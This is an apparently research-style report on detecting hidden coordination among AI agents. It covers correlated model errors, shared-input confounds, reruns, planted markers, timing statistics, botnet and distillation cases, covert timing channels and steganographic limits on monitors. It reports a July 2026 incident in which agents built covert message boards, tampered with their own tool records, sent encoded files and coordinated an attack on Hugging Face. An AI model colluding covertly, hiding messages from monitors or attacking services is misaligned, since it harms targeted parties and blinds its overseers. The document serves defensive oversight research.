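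Different models also give the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On another with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. The models answered separately and had no channel between them, so contact cannot explain the agreement.

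The 60% figure makes a shared mistake weaker evidence of coordination. If mistakes were random, one shared wrong answer would have a likelihood ratio of up to 3, and ten would have a combined ratio of up to about 59,000. With 60% agreement, the ratio is at most 1.7 for one shared mistake and about 165 for ten. The evidence is weaker still when two models are closely related. Kim and colleagues found two versions of Meta's Llama that agreed on 97% of the questions both got wrong, which makes each shared mistake almost worthless as evidence. They also found that a Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of such questions, although they knew of no publicly stated link between the two. An overseer who assumes that models from different developers are independent could therefore badly overestimate the evidence from their shared mistakes.

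We also need to compare agreement with what accuracy alone would produce. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) use a measure that subtracts this expected agreement from the observed agreement, then divides by the largest difference possible. A score of 0 means two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means perfect agreement. The measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Across 130 models, they found that similarity to models from other developers rose with capability. Kim and colleagues likewise found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

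More recent models show the pattern too. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) had three observers infer a teammate's hidden traits, such as its goals or the conventions it follows in a card game. With GPT-5.4-mini, an observer was wrong 32% of the time and all three were wrong 16% of the time. With Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 11% and 9%. If the Opus 5.5 observers' errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong only 0.15% of the time. Instead, when one copy was wrong, the other two were also wrong about four times in five.

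These measurements are all of answers, so they don't directly give a false positive rate for file names or handles. They do suggest that the problem will persist as models improve, because better models make fewer mistakes but are more likely to share the ones they make.

Matching behaviour can also come from a shared input that looks irrelevant. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, formed groups of four agents, each a separate call to GPT-6 Sol, that could not communicate. They asked each agent whether to take part in an activity, where the group did best if a third of its members took part. The prompt included an identifier, a long string of random digits with no bearing on the task. When all four agents had the same identifier, 91% of groups were unanimous, compared with the 19% expected if the agents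 had chosen independently. When each agent had a different identifier, the groups performed about as well as independent choosers would.

The model seems to have treated the identifier as a number and taken part if that number fell in the lowest third of the possible range. An identical prompt was not enough to make the agents act alike, since groups without any identifier were unanimous 39% of the time, close to the 33% expected. The identifiers did not have to be identical either. In one widely used format, the first digits encode the time of creation, so identifiers made in the same millisecond start with the same digits and count as small numbers. Groups with four different identifiers of this kind took part 95% of the time. An overseer comparing these agents would see four different identifiers, no messages, and nearly identical behaviour.

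Telling the agents to choose at random and independently reduced unanimity under a shared identifier only to 61%, where independent choices would have given 18%. Ezaki and colleagues got better results in a related task by supplying a random number with each decision. Four models followed the number in 383 of 384 answers. An overseer could give each agent its own random draws in advance, which would remove one source of innocent matches and make the remaining matches stronger evidence of coordination.

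### Mailboxes and simultaneous exits

In the July 2026 incident, some agents looked coordinated in some respect but probably were not. On the evening of 9 July, an agent on OpenAI's message board created a directory as its personal mailbox, with "MAILBOX" in the name, and asked another agent to put a reply inside, but no agent ever did. About five hours later, an agent called 23619E created a directory with "INBOX" in its name for the same purpose. METR believes the second agent came up with the idea independently.

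Both agents faced a board whose top level had become too crowded to read comfortably. They also ran in the same kind of environment, probably on the same model. In its reasoning, 23619E noted that replying inside a directory was not the existing convention and that it might introduce a new one. An agent that had copied the idea would be unlikely to write this, though 23619E might have read the earlier announcement without connecting it to its own idea. Searching 23619E's transcript for the earlier mailbox's name would help check whether it had.

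Later mailboxes did spread by copying. About eight hours after 23619E's inbox appeared, another agent created one. Seven minutes later, a third agent looked inside the second agent's inbox, described it in its reasoning as a new convention, and made its own. This is the earliest clear case of copying that METR found. The directories would look much the same in a list of names, but the copied one can be identified because there is a record of the agent reading the original just before it made its own.

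Agents also invented the message boards more than once. After OpenAI erased the old board on 6 July, agents took about two days to start new ones, and the founder of the main board did not know that other agents were already exchanging messages elsewhere in the same system. Researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to improvise message boards since at least May. A new board with the same purpose as the old one is therefore weak evidence that any message survived the wipe.

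An overseer who has learned to expect common causes could also make the opposite mistake and dismiss real contact as coincidence. The main board's founder made this mistake when other agents began replying to it. It concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, when they had actually found its message.

Simultaneous endings are just as ambiguous, because agents that stop together may have planned to withdraw or may have been stopped by something else. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped at once. All eleven agents that METR's analysis had classed as the main coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face were gone by early that day. METR thinks an outside process probably killed the runs, because so many stopped together and it had not seen the agents discuss a moment when their budgets would run out. The agents that stopped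 included large parts of two batches with different start times, which also counts against a simple time limit. METR does not know what the process was, and it did not examine the ends of the transcripts to confirm that the runs were cut short.

A smaller cluster on 9 July probably had a different explanation. Seven agents stopped within five minutes, while no other five-minute interval in the surrounding 16 hours had more than four exits. Volunteers had been testing a way to tamper with their own tool records by injecting an oversized output, and another agent warned the board to stop the experiment because the volunteers had all gone silent. If the test crashed their runs, as METR suspects but did not confirm, the simultaneous exits were a by-product of coordination. The overseer could not have told the two clusters apart from the exit times alone, but could from the messages sent just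 before the exits.

### Warning signs in bid rigging

Competition authorities have a similar problem with bid rigging, in which companies that should be competing for a contract secretly agree who will win it. The OECD's guidelines for procurement officials list warning signs of bid rigging (OECD, 2025).

Many of the signs are incidental traces. Officials should look for bids from different companies that contain the same spelling mistakes, miscalculations or page-numbering errors. They should also check whether the bids name the same author in their metadata, came from the same IP address, or were created at about the same time. The reasoning is that rival companies have different staff, so they should make different mistakes.

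That assumption fails for copies of one model, which in effect all have the same author. Two innocent agents may share a misspelling, a document template and a creation time because the same model wrote both files and the same scaffold started both runs. Most of the listed document signs therefore have a much lower likelihood ratio for agents than for companies.

Some of the signs carry over better to agents. The OECD lists bids that contain a competitor's phone number or letterhead, and statements that reveal knowledge of a competitor's price before it is public. A shared habit does not easily explain how one company got another's private details. The equivalent for agents would be a run that uses a session key issued only to another run, or that mentions a result only another run had obtained.

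According to the guidelines, none of these signs is proof. A company might skip a tender because it is busy, or bid high because it honestly expects higher costs. Officials should keep the documents, write down what they saw and report serious suspicions to the competition authority. Proof would require evidence of the agreement itself, or at least evidence that private information passed between the bidders and changed what they did.

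According to the OECD, a suspicious pattern over time is a better indicator than a single suspicious tender. This advice needs care with AI agents, because a common cause can produce repeated matches as reliably as collusion can. If the same two agents match on 50 tasks in a row, they may be colluding, or they may have had the same prompt each time. Repetition becomes informative when conditions change between tasks, particularly if the agents match only when they can communicate. An overseer who controls the agents' environment can vary these conditions deliberately, which competition authorities can rarely do with companies.

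### Rerunning agents in isolation

The most direct way to estimate how often innocent agents produce a trace is to run them in isolation. The overseer keeps the original model, prompt, scaffold and task, removes every way for the agents to communicate, and counts how often the trace appears. The password test and the identifier experiment are baselines of this kind. If isolated agents often produce the same trace, a match is weak evidence of contact.

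The baseline has to reproduce every common cause, including ones that seem trivial. When Ezaki and colleagues changed the identifier's label from "agent_id" to "record_id", the identifier's measured influence on GPT-6 Sol's choices fell from 0.84 to 0.38, on a scale where 1 means the model always follows the rule. An overseer who renamed the field before rerunning the agents could conclude that uncoordinated agents rarely match, when they usually do under the original label.

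Comparing against the wrong innocent case causes a similar error. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that language models give strikingly similar answers even to open-ended requests, with word-for-word overlaps between models from different developers. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that the original study compared these answers with responses to unrelated prompts. Among answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, 20% to 32% of pairs pass the study's similarity threshold. The original study's pairs pass two to three times as often, so some extra similarity may remain. An overseer should compare two suspects with innocent agents doing the same job, because almost any pair will look suspicious when compared with agents doing unrelated jobs.

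Showing that a trace is rare takes many reruns. In one test by Ezaki and colleagues, Gemini 3.8 Flash took a particular action in none of 1,008 trials, but the true rate could still have been as high as 0.37%. By the same calculation, an overseer would need about 3,700 trials without a match to bring the upper limit down to 0.1%. That many trials is practical for a one-line question, but much less so for agents that work for days.

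Sometimes a rerun is impossible. OpenAI deactivated its internal research model after the incident and restricted access to it, so METR could not query the main model behind the attack. Even a perfect baseline can show only that innocent agents would seldom have matched. To judge whether the original pair coordinated, the overseer still has to combine this with the prior odds.

### Cutting the suspected channel

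Another option is to close the route the agents may be using and see whether the matches stop. If two agents keep choosing the same odd names after they lose access to a shared folder, the folder was probably not the reason, unless they had already agreed on the names or found another route.

If the matches do stop, the folder probably contributed to them, but the agents may not have used it to exchange messages. In the GPT-6 Sol experiment, removing the shared identifier also made the matching behaviour disappear, and those agents never communicated. A shared folder can have the same effect if both agents take their file names from an old example stored in it. To tell these explanations apart, the overseer can give each agent a private copy of the folder with identical contents, so that both keep the common cause but neither can see what the other writes. If the matches then stop, they are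 much harder to explain without contact.

A cut may also alert the agents. The OECD advises officials to question bidders without revealing their suspicions, because the bidders might destroy evidence. When Hugging Face shut out OpenAI's agents on 13 July, some noticed that their credentials had stopped working. One took the failure for an overloaded service and decided to wait, while another reported the dead credential to the message board. A private copy of the folder is less conspicuous than an error message, but agents expecting a reply may still notice that none arrives.

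### Planting a marker with each agent

The overseer can also put a different random string in each agent's environment, perhaps in a configuration file or working notes, and search for it in the other agents' work. If the string has 128 random bits, an agent without access to it has about a 1 in 3 × 10³⁸ chance of producing it. Even with half a million pairs to check, a match practically rules out coincidence. The overseer must generate the strings with a proper random number generator, because a language model asked to invent 1,000 unique markers might repeat itself.

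Planted markers, such as watermarks, are deliberate, but an agent that copies marked material into another agent's files carries the marker along incidentally. Some tasks also contain natural markers. For example, the bug number in PHASEONE10841's handle would be good evidence in the transcript of an agent with a different task, but much weaker evidence in the transcripts of the agents that shared its task.

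A marker found in the wrong place shows that information travelled from one environment to another, but not that the agents meant to exchange it. A backup script could have copied the file, or the overseer's own tool could have written both agents' notes to the same log. Access records can help the overseer identify the cause by showing which process read the file and when.

Finding no markers is weaker evidence. An agent can pass on an idea in its own words, without the marker, or compress a file so that a plain text search misses it. OpenAI's agents routinely sent files in compressed and encoded pieces, and METR could decode only 4,489 of the 5,855 files it identified. The overseer should therefore search the recipients' transcripts as well as the channel, because when an agent unpacks and reads a file, the marker may appear in its transcript in plain text.

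If the overseer puts the marker in an identifier that agents use to make decisions, the agents might behave differently, and giving each one a different value could remove the match under investigation. A file comment that the agent is likely to share but has no reason to interpret would be a safer place.

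## What can timing and shared identifiers show on public platforms and networks?

Companies that run social networks and AI services look for hidden coordination among accounts that belong to other people. They can't rerun a suspicious account in isolation or plant a marker in its working files, so they judge a match between accounts by comparing them with others on the same service. Researchers developed many of these methods before AI agents were common, but the methods rely on the same kinds of trace, such as reused names, shared links and timestamps.

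### Linking accounts that share a trace

*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that works with almost any trace. An investigator first picks a trace that coordination would probably leave, such as the images that accounts post. The investigator then lists which accounts posted which images and links any two accounts that posted any of the same ones, with a stronger link for a greater overlap. After removing the weaker links, the investigator looks for clusters of accounts that are still connected. Rare items can count for more than popular ones, since many accounts may mention the same celebrity without coordinating.

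Pacheco and colleagues tried the method on five sets of Twitter data:

| Trace | Which accounts they linked | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Handles | Accounts that had used the same handle | 7,879 linked accounts |
| Images | The most similar 1% of pairs | 315 accounts in three clusters, for or against the Hong Kong protests |
| Hashtags | Accounts that used the same sequence of five or more in a day | 1,809 accounts over about three months |
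| Retweets | The most similar 0.5% of pairs | Clusters for and against the White Helmets, a Syrian volunteer group |
| Timing | The 0.5% of pairs that most often posted in the same half-hours | Clusters promoting cryptocurrencies, plus spam and advertising |

Shared handles are a strong trace of coordination because only one Twitter account can hold a given handle at a time. A single handover may be innocent, if a stranger picks up an abandoned name, but this doesn't easily explain a group that rotates several names. One cluster of six accounts passed around seven handles, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, and posed as fundraisers for both sides.

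Timing was weaker evidence. Unrelated accounts post within the same half hour fairly often by chance, so the investigators considered only accounts with at least eight posts. When they checked the clusters by hand, they found that many of the accounts had nothing to do with cryptocurrency but seemed to be coordinating on something else.

The 404 accounts in the largest hashtag cluster on one day all used an app called Backfire Trump, which sent tweets to President Trump on its users' behalf after gun deaths. The matching hashtags came from the app, so the users need not have been in contact with one another.

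The method doesn't show whether coordination is malicious or automated. Pacheco and colleagues could score accounts for signs of automation in three of their cases, and in two of these most of the coordinated accounts looked human. The method also doesn't show that the links it keeps are surprising, because there is a most similar 0.5% of pairs even on a platform where nobody is coordinating.

### Deciding what chance would produce

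Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) add the missing statistical test in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*. They shuffle the records of who posted what, keeping each account as active and each item as popular as before, and calculate how often chance would make two accounts as similar as they are in the real data. On a scale where 1 means two accounts use the same mix of hashtags, the typical similarity after shuffling rises from about 0.2 when each account has used ten hashtags to above 0.9 when each has used 500. A fixed similarity threshold would therefore tend to flag the busiest accounts, whether or not they coordinate.

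In data from a Cuban influence operation, two pairs of accounts each had a similarity of about 0.74. Chance would produce a similarity that high less than 1% of the time for the less active pair, but more than 90% of the time for the busier pair.

Silva and colleagues then combined evidence from retweets, hashtags and links to rank accounts in nine operations that platforms had already identified. Their best version had an average AUROC of about 0.75. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random account from the operation above a random ordinary account, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Results ranged from 1.0 for a Venezuelan operation to 0.34 for an Iranian one, where the method usually ranked ordinary accounts as more suspicious than the operation's own. An investigator would not know in advance how well the method would work on a new operation.

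What timing can show also depends on how "chance" is defined. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) compares four definitions. The loosest lets an account act at any moment in the period, and another limits it to the dates when it was active. A third keeps each account's habits by hour and day of the week. The last keeps each item's burst of popularity, so two accounts don't look suspicious merely because both reacted to the same viral post. Across 26 known operations, the choice of definition changed whether most types of trace were strong enough for detection.

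A worked example shows how large the effect can be. Two agents each act 50 times a day at random moments, and an overseer counts a coincidence whenever they act within five seconds of each other. There are 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs of actions. A day has 86,400 seconds, and one agent's action can fall up to five seconds before or after the other's, so each pair has a 10 in 86,400 chance of coinciding. The expected number of coincidences per day is:

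2,500 × 10 ÷ 86,400 ≈ 0.29

The number of coincidences roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare independent events, so the probability of four or more is about 0.0002. An overseer who saw four would have good reason to investigate.

But if a scheduler starts every action exactly on the minute, the two agents have only 1,440 possible moments in a day to act. They will share 2,500 ÷ 1,440 ≈ 1.7 of them on average, and the probability of sharing four or more is about 0.1, even though the agents pick their minutes independently and have no contact. The table adds a case in which both agents work the same eight hours, and shows how many uncoordinated pairs among 1,000 such agents would have four or more coincidences in a day.

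| When the agents act | Expected coincidences | Probability of four or more | Innocent pairs with four or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any time of day | 0.29 | 0.0002 | About 120 |
| Any time in the same eight hours | 0.87 | 0.012 | About 6,000 |
| Any time of day, but always on the minute | 1.7 | 0.1 | About 49,000 |

If the overseer knows about the scheduler, eight or nine coincidences are about as surprising as four would be if there were no scheduler. An overseer who controls the scheduler can do better by delaying each start by a random fraction of a minute, which brings the expected number of coincidences back to 0.29. Agents responding directly to each other's actions should still coincide.

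### The fox8 botnet

Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, describe a network of fake Twitter accounts whose operator exposed it by accident. The accounts posted text from a language model, apparently ChatGPT, without an effective filter, so they sometimes posted the model's refusals. Yang and Menczer searched for the phrase "as an ai language model" and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts between October 2022 and April 2023.

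The phrase was weak evidence by itself. In a sample of 100 of these accounts, 76 probably belonged to people sharing something ChatGPT had written. But several of the others kept linking to the same three websites, including fox8.news. A search for accounts linking to any of the three found 1,140, and Yang and Menczer concluded that they belonged to one botnet.

Some of the best supporting evidence came from the websites and didn't depend on what the accounts had posted. All three sites used the same IP address, seemed to share a design template, and had domains registered within two days of each other. The accounts also interacted unusually often. Within the botnet, 0.2% of pairs had a reply between them, compared with 0.016% of pairs among other accounts that had used the phrase.

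Tools that examined accounts one at a time did badly. Botometer, which scores accounts for signs of automation, caught almost none of the 1,140. OpenAI's text classifier had an F1 of 0.84 on a test set that was half bots and half humans, but when Yang and Menczer applied it to 1,986 randomly chosen accounts, it labelled 815 of them as bots. They checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious. Short tweets caused many of the errors, and even "thank you" and "amen" scored above the cut-off.

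The accidental refusals are also a biased sample of the botnet's posts. About 81% of them came from requests for harmful or negative content, but models rarely refuse harmless requests, so harmless posts would seldom have left this trace. An operator could also easily avoid leaving it by filtering out the phrase with a keyword search or switching to a model that doesn't refuse.

### Accounts that harvested Claude's outputs

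Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese AI developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Many of the prompts would have looked harmless alone. They looked suspicious together because hundreds of accounts sent tens of thousands of variations on the same prompt, all aimed at one narrow ability.

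Anthropic relied on different traces for each company. The accounts it attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns, which suggested that someone was dividing the work between them. For Moonshot AI, request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic used metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, then checked the timing against the company's public product plans. Anthropic was still watching the MiniMax accounts when it released a new Claude model, and they redirected nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours.

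Synchronised traffic and shared payments are evidence that accounts belong together, but they don't identify who is behind them. The metadata was more useful for that, and Anthropic says it used it to trace some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers. The MiniMax accounts' rapid switch to the new model is good evidence that they had a common purpose, but weaker evidence about who controlled them, since any developer copying Claude would want the latest version.

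The companies reached Claude through proxy services, which resell access to AI models. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. This would make some of the traces less reliable, because customers of the same reseller may share an IP address or payment method without sharing a goal. Moonshot also used several types of account, which made its campaign harder to recognise as a single operation.

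Anthropic says it has high confidence in all three attributions and that industry partners saw some of the same activity. But its announcement doesn't include the underlying metadata or a false positive rate, so outsiders can't tell how many innocent accounts the same methods would have flagged.

### Posting intervals on Moltbook

On Moltbook, the social platform for AI agents, researchers wanted to know which agents acted autonomously and which had a person telling them what to post. Li tried to separate them by how evenly they spaced their posts, using this measure:

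coefficient of variation = standard deviation of intervals ÷ mean interval

An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. Li classed agents that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% counted as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as unclear. The other 82% of all agents had too few posts to classify.

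The measure can misclassify an agent that wakes on a perfectly regular schedule, because the agent decides at each wake-up, or heartbeat, whether to post. If it posts with probability *p* each time, independently, its score will be √(1 − *p*). An agent that wakes exactly every four hours and posts half the time therefore scores about 0.71, which is in the unclear range. It would have to post on more than three-quarters of its wake-ups to count as autonomous.

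The length of the heartbeat is also in doubt. Li assumes at least four hours, but *Form Without Function* gives a default of 30 minutes. The agents that Li classed as autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day. This fits the shorter heartbeat better, since an agent that wakes every four hours would have to post more than once per wake-up to reach that median.

Li had no record of which agents people were steering, so the main check on the method was a shutdown. Moltbook went offline after a security breach and reset every agent's login before it returned on 3 February. Among agents that posted in the first six hours after the return, 87.7% had irregular timing, which Li takes as a sign that people had to log their agents back in. But Li also reports that the autonomous share jumped to 47.9% between 3 and 6 February, and explains that heartbeat-driven agents returned before people did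 because they needed no manual reconfiguration. These explanations contradict each other, so the shutdown is weak support for the method. Li also says the shutdown lasted 44 hours, although the paper's own timestamps are about 68 hours apart.

Even a reliable version would only show whether a person was steering an agent. It would not show whether agents were coordinating, because autonomous agents can coordinate and a person can steer an agent that works alone. An operator could also imitate a heartbeat by sending prompts on a schedule.

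Li measured the gaps between different accounts' comments to look for coordination. Four accounts had written 32% of the comments collected in the first part of the study, nearly all of them on 5 February. When two or more of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between them was 12 seconds. Unconnected agents can comment close together if they all react quickly to a new post, but that doesn't easily explain these gaps, because the four accounts took about 12 minutes on average to respond. For comparison, *Form Without Function* found that the median first comment on Moltbook arrived 55 seconds after the post.

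Li concludes that one person ran all four accounts with a script. The content of the comments fits that conclusion less well. Each account's comments were more varied than a typical account's, and comments from different accounts in the group were no more alike than comments from the same account. Li acknowledges that this could mean there were several operators, or one who deliberately varied the prompts.

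*Agents in the Wild* (2026) looked for agents with shared operators on Moltbook using four signs: duplicate posts, activity in the same ten-minute windows, numbered versions of one name, and agents replying to their own posts. Of 27,270 agents, 3,734 (13.7%) showed at least one sign, but only 20 showed three or more. Many of the 3,734 are probably false leads, since an agent can reply to itself without a partner. In the largest group of duplicates, 136 agents posted the same command for creating a cryptocurrency token 2,411 times. Unconnected agents that wanted the token would presumably have posted the same command.

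Moltbook itself could also make agents change their behaviour at the same time. Each agent regularly fetches an instruction file from the platform and follows it. *Form Without Function* traces three large swings in activity to changes in these files, including a redesign in March that halved the number of daily posts.

### Tests for covert timing channels

On computer networks, the timing of packets (small units of network data) can carry a message that a firewall inspecting their contents would not detect. *IP Covert Timing Channels* (Cabuk, Brodley and Shields, 2004) describes a channel in which the sender and receiver divide time into short intervals. The sender transmits a packet during an interval to signal a 1 and sends nothing to signal a 0. With intervals of 0.06 seconds, the channel carried about 17 bits per second between two universities, and nearly 98% of characters arrived correctly.

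Their regularity test looks for traffic whose variability is too constant. It splits the traffic into windows of, for example, 100 packets and calculates σ, the standard deviation of the gaps between packets, for each window. It then compares every pair of windows *i* and *j*:

regularity = standard deviation of ( |σᵢ − σⱼ| ÷ σᵢ )

Ordinary traffic is steady at some times and erratic at others, so σ changes a lot and the score is high, whereas the covert channel scores low because it uses the same encoding throughout. The test caught the simplest version of the channel every time with no false positives, but it failed when the sender switched between interval lengths or mixed in stretches of ordinary traffic.

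Cabuk and colleagues had more success with a test called ε-similarity, which sorts the gaps by length and counts how many are almost identical to the next one. Gaps in the covert channel cluster at multiples of the interval, even if the sender uses several intervals. This test also caught the simplest channel every time, but missed it about nine times in ten when half the traffic was ordinary, which also halves the channel's capacity. The false positive rate was 10% for most settings, but this figure is rough because the researchers tested only ten innocent samples of each type of traffic.

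Gianvecchio and Wang (2007), in *Detecting Covert Timing Channels*, use entropy, a measure of unpredictability. If outcome *x* has probability *P*(*x*), the entropy is:

*H* = −Σ *P*(*x*) log *P*(*x*)

Their entropy test sorts the gaps by length into 65,536 bins, sized so that ordinary traffic would fill them evenly. Traffic with an unusual mix of lengths fills the bins unevenly, which lowers the entropy. A companion test, corrected conditional entropy, checks the order of the gaps by measuring how hard each one is to predict from those before it. The correction is necessary because a long pattern may appear only once in a short sample and seem perfectly predictable.

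The researchers tried these tests, along with the regularity test and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, on three channels. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest difference between two distributions. The table shows the share of covert samples that each test caught at a 1% false positive rate.

| Test | Simple channel | Replay channel | JitterBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 100% | 2% | 1% |
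| Regularity | 49% | 4% | 2% |
| Entropy | 100% | 2% | 100% |
| Corrected conditional entropy | 100% | 100% | 4% |

The replay channel copies its gaps from real traffic but arranges them to encode a message. Its mix of gap lengths is therefore normal, and only the test that examines their order can detect it. JitterBug, a device hidden in a keyboard, delays keystrokes by up to 20 milliseconds to leak what someone types. It preserves most of the natural order but slightly changes the gap lengths, so the entropy test detects it and the test of order does not.

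The regularity test did worse here than in the original experiments, even on the simple channel, partly because this version of the channel rotated between three interval lengths. Gianvecchio and Wang say the more important reason is that ordinary traffic varies so much that the test needs a very strict cut-off to keep false positives at 1%. They also expect senders to adapt by replaying longer stretches of real traffic or using smaller delays. Both changes would slow the channel down, and they leave open whether either would be practical.

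These tests would be hard to apply to agents that act only occasionally. Each sample contained 2,000 gaps, which would take 40 days to collect from an agent that acts 50 times a day. The entropy tests also used 10 million ordinary packets to set their bins, and an overseer may not have a comparable record of innocent agents. A regular rhythm on Moltbook suggests that an agent is following its normal heartbeat, but on a network it may suggest a hidden message.

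### Groups that nobody has found

Field cases include only groups that someone noticed. Yang and Menczer found the fox8 botnet because its operator was careless, and they call it "likely the tip of the iceberg". Nobody knows how many similar botnets successfully filtered out their refusals, so we can't say what fraction a search for refusals would catch.

Datasets of known operations don't solve this problem. Silva and colleagues treated an account as part of an operation if a platform had attributed it to one. An account the platform had missed could have been counted as innocent, and a detector that correctly flagged it would have appeared to be wrong. Their method also needs a minimum amount of activity, which only about half of the roughly 9,800 labelled accounts had. The results therefore describe accounts that a platform had already identified and that were active enough to test.

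Iannucci and colleagues instead calculate what size of group any test could find. They give each pair of accounts a score based on −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that chance would make their actions at least as close in time. This quantity averages 1 for innocent pairs and 1 + μ for coordinating pairs, so μ measures how strong the signal is. For a small group of *k* accounts among *n*, no test is reliable unless μ is greater than about:

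√( 2 ln(*n* ÷ *k*) ÷ (*k* − 1) )

Below this limit, the false positive rate and the miss rate of any test add up to at least 34%. For ten colluders among 1,000 agents, the limit is about 1, so the average for colluding pairs would have to be at least twice the average for innocent pairs. The formula is only a rough guide at this size, because it describes very large populations and assumes the pairs' scores are independent.

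A signal somewhat above the limit may still be impractical to find. The most powerful search that Iannucci and colleagues analyse checks every possible group, and 1,000 agents contain about 2.6 × 10²³ groups of ten. Combining several types of trace lowers the limit, and four independent types with equally strong signals would halve it. But an overseer can't assume the types are independent when agents share a model and a scaffold.

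Finding a suspicious cluster isn't conclusive either. Iannucci and colleagues could extract a cluster of unusually synchronised accounts for nearly every type of trace, even when the cluster did not match the real operation, so a platform that reports one may have found the wrong group. A platform that reports nothing may still have coordinated groups whose signal is too weak to detect. To measure how often a detector misses such groups, researchers need cases where they know who the colluders are, which usually means setting up the collusion themselves.

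## Does the theory of hidden communication rule out detection?

A platform that finds no coordinated accounts may have missed some because they hid their messages well. Since the 1980s, cryptographers have studied how well a sender can hide a message. They have proved that under certain conditions no test of the content can detect the hidden message, however much computing power the overseer has. These proofs apply to what agents write to one another, so an overseer might still notice the coordination from other evidence, such as how the agents made contact or what they did afterwards.

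### The prisoners' problem

Simmons (1984), in *The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel*, imagined two prisoners who want to plan an escape. The warden lets them exchange messages but reads every one, and will put both in solitary confinement if he spots a code. So they need messages that carry the plan but look innocent. With AI agents, the overseer is the warden, and the messages are progress reports, code comments or anything else that one agent writes and another reads.

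Simmons showed that the prisoners could hide a message in authentication codes, which are extra bits that let a recipient check that nobody has altered a message. He later summarised the trade-off in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*. If each message has *r* bits of authentication, the prisoners can use *l* of them for the hidden message, which leaves *r* − *l* for authentication. With 20 bits, a forged message has about a one in a million chance of passing the check. If the prisoners divert five of the bits, the chance rises to about one in 33,000, but the visible message stays the same. Under reasonable conditions, noticing the hidden channel is as hard as breaking the cipher behind the codes.

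### How much evidence each message gives

In 1998 the cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed a way to measure how well a system hides messages, which Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, take as their starting point. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that an innocent agent writes message *x*, and *Q*(*x*) the probability that an agent hiding something writes it. The relative entropy between the two is:

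*D* = Σ *P*(*x*) ln( *P*(*x*) ÷ *Q*(*x*) )

*D* is the average logarithm of a likelihood ratio. It measures, in units called nats, how far an innocent message moves the overseer, on average, towards concluding that its sender is innocent. A system is ε-secure if *D* is at most ε.

Suppose innocent agents begin half their status updates with "Done" and half with "Finished", while a flaw in the hiding method makes colluding agents choose "Done" 52.2% of the time. The relative entropy is then about 0.001 nats. A single update provides almost no evidence, because a colluder is only 1.04 times as likely as an innocent agent to write "Done".

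If the relative entropy is zero, innocent and message-carrying content have exactly the same distribution. Every possible message then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so reading more messages never changes the overseer's odds that the agents are colluding. A test that flags 1% of innocent agents will also flag 1% of colluders. Wang and Moulin, in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, call a system that meets this condition perfectly secure.

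For an imperfect system, the errors of any test that examines *n* independent messages must satisfy:

false positive rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − √( *n*ε ÷ 2 )

A test that flags agents at random has error rates that add up to 1, so no test can beat guessing by more than the square root. The formula follows from Pinsker's inequality, which limits how differently any test can treat two distributions with a given relative entropy. Relative entropy adds up over independent messages, so *n* of them give at most *n*ε. The table shows the limits for a system that leaks 0.001 nats per message.

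| Messages examined | Lowest sum of the two error rates | Most colluders a test could catch with 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.93 | 8% |
| 100 | 0.78 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 72% |
| 2,000 | 0 | No limit |

These limits apply to the best possible test, so real tests may do worse. At 2,000 messages the formula no longer rules out a perfect test, but this doesn't mean that one exists.

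Even at the 100-message limit, a test with 1% false positives would raise mostly false alarms if only 1% of agents were hiding messages.

### Small flaws add up over many messages

Ker's *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* considers a criminal who splits a secret into pieces and hides them in some of the photographs on a computer. An investigator who tests each photograph separately will get many false positives, even if the computer's owner is innocent. Pooled detection instead combines the results from all the photographs into one verdict. Ker tried several ways to do this, including counting the positive readings and averaging the readings.

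In tests on samples from a set of 14,000 photographs, pooling made very small payloads detectable. When the hidden data took up 0.1% of the total capacity, the pooled tests could not detect it with 100 photographs and were unreliable with 1,000. With 4,000, the best test could catch half the cases with hidden data at a very low false positive rate.

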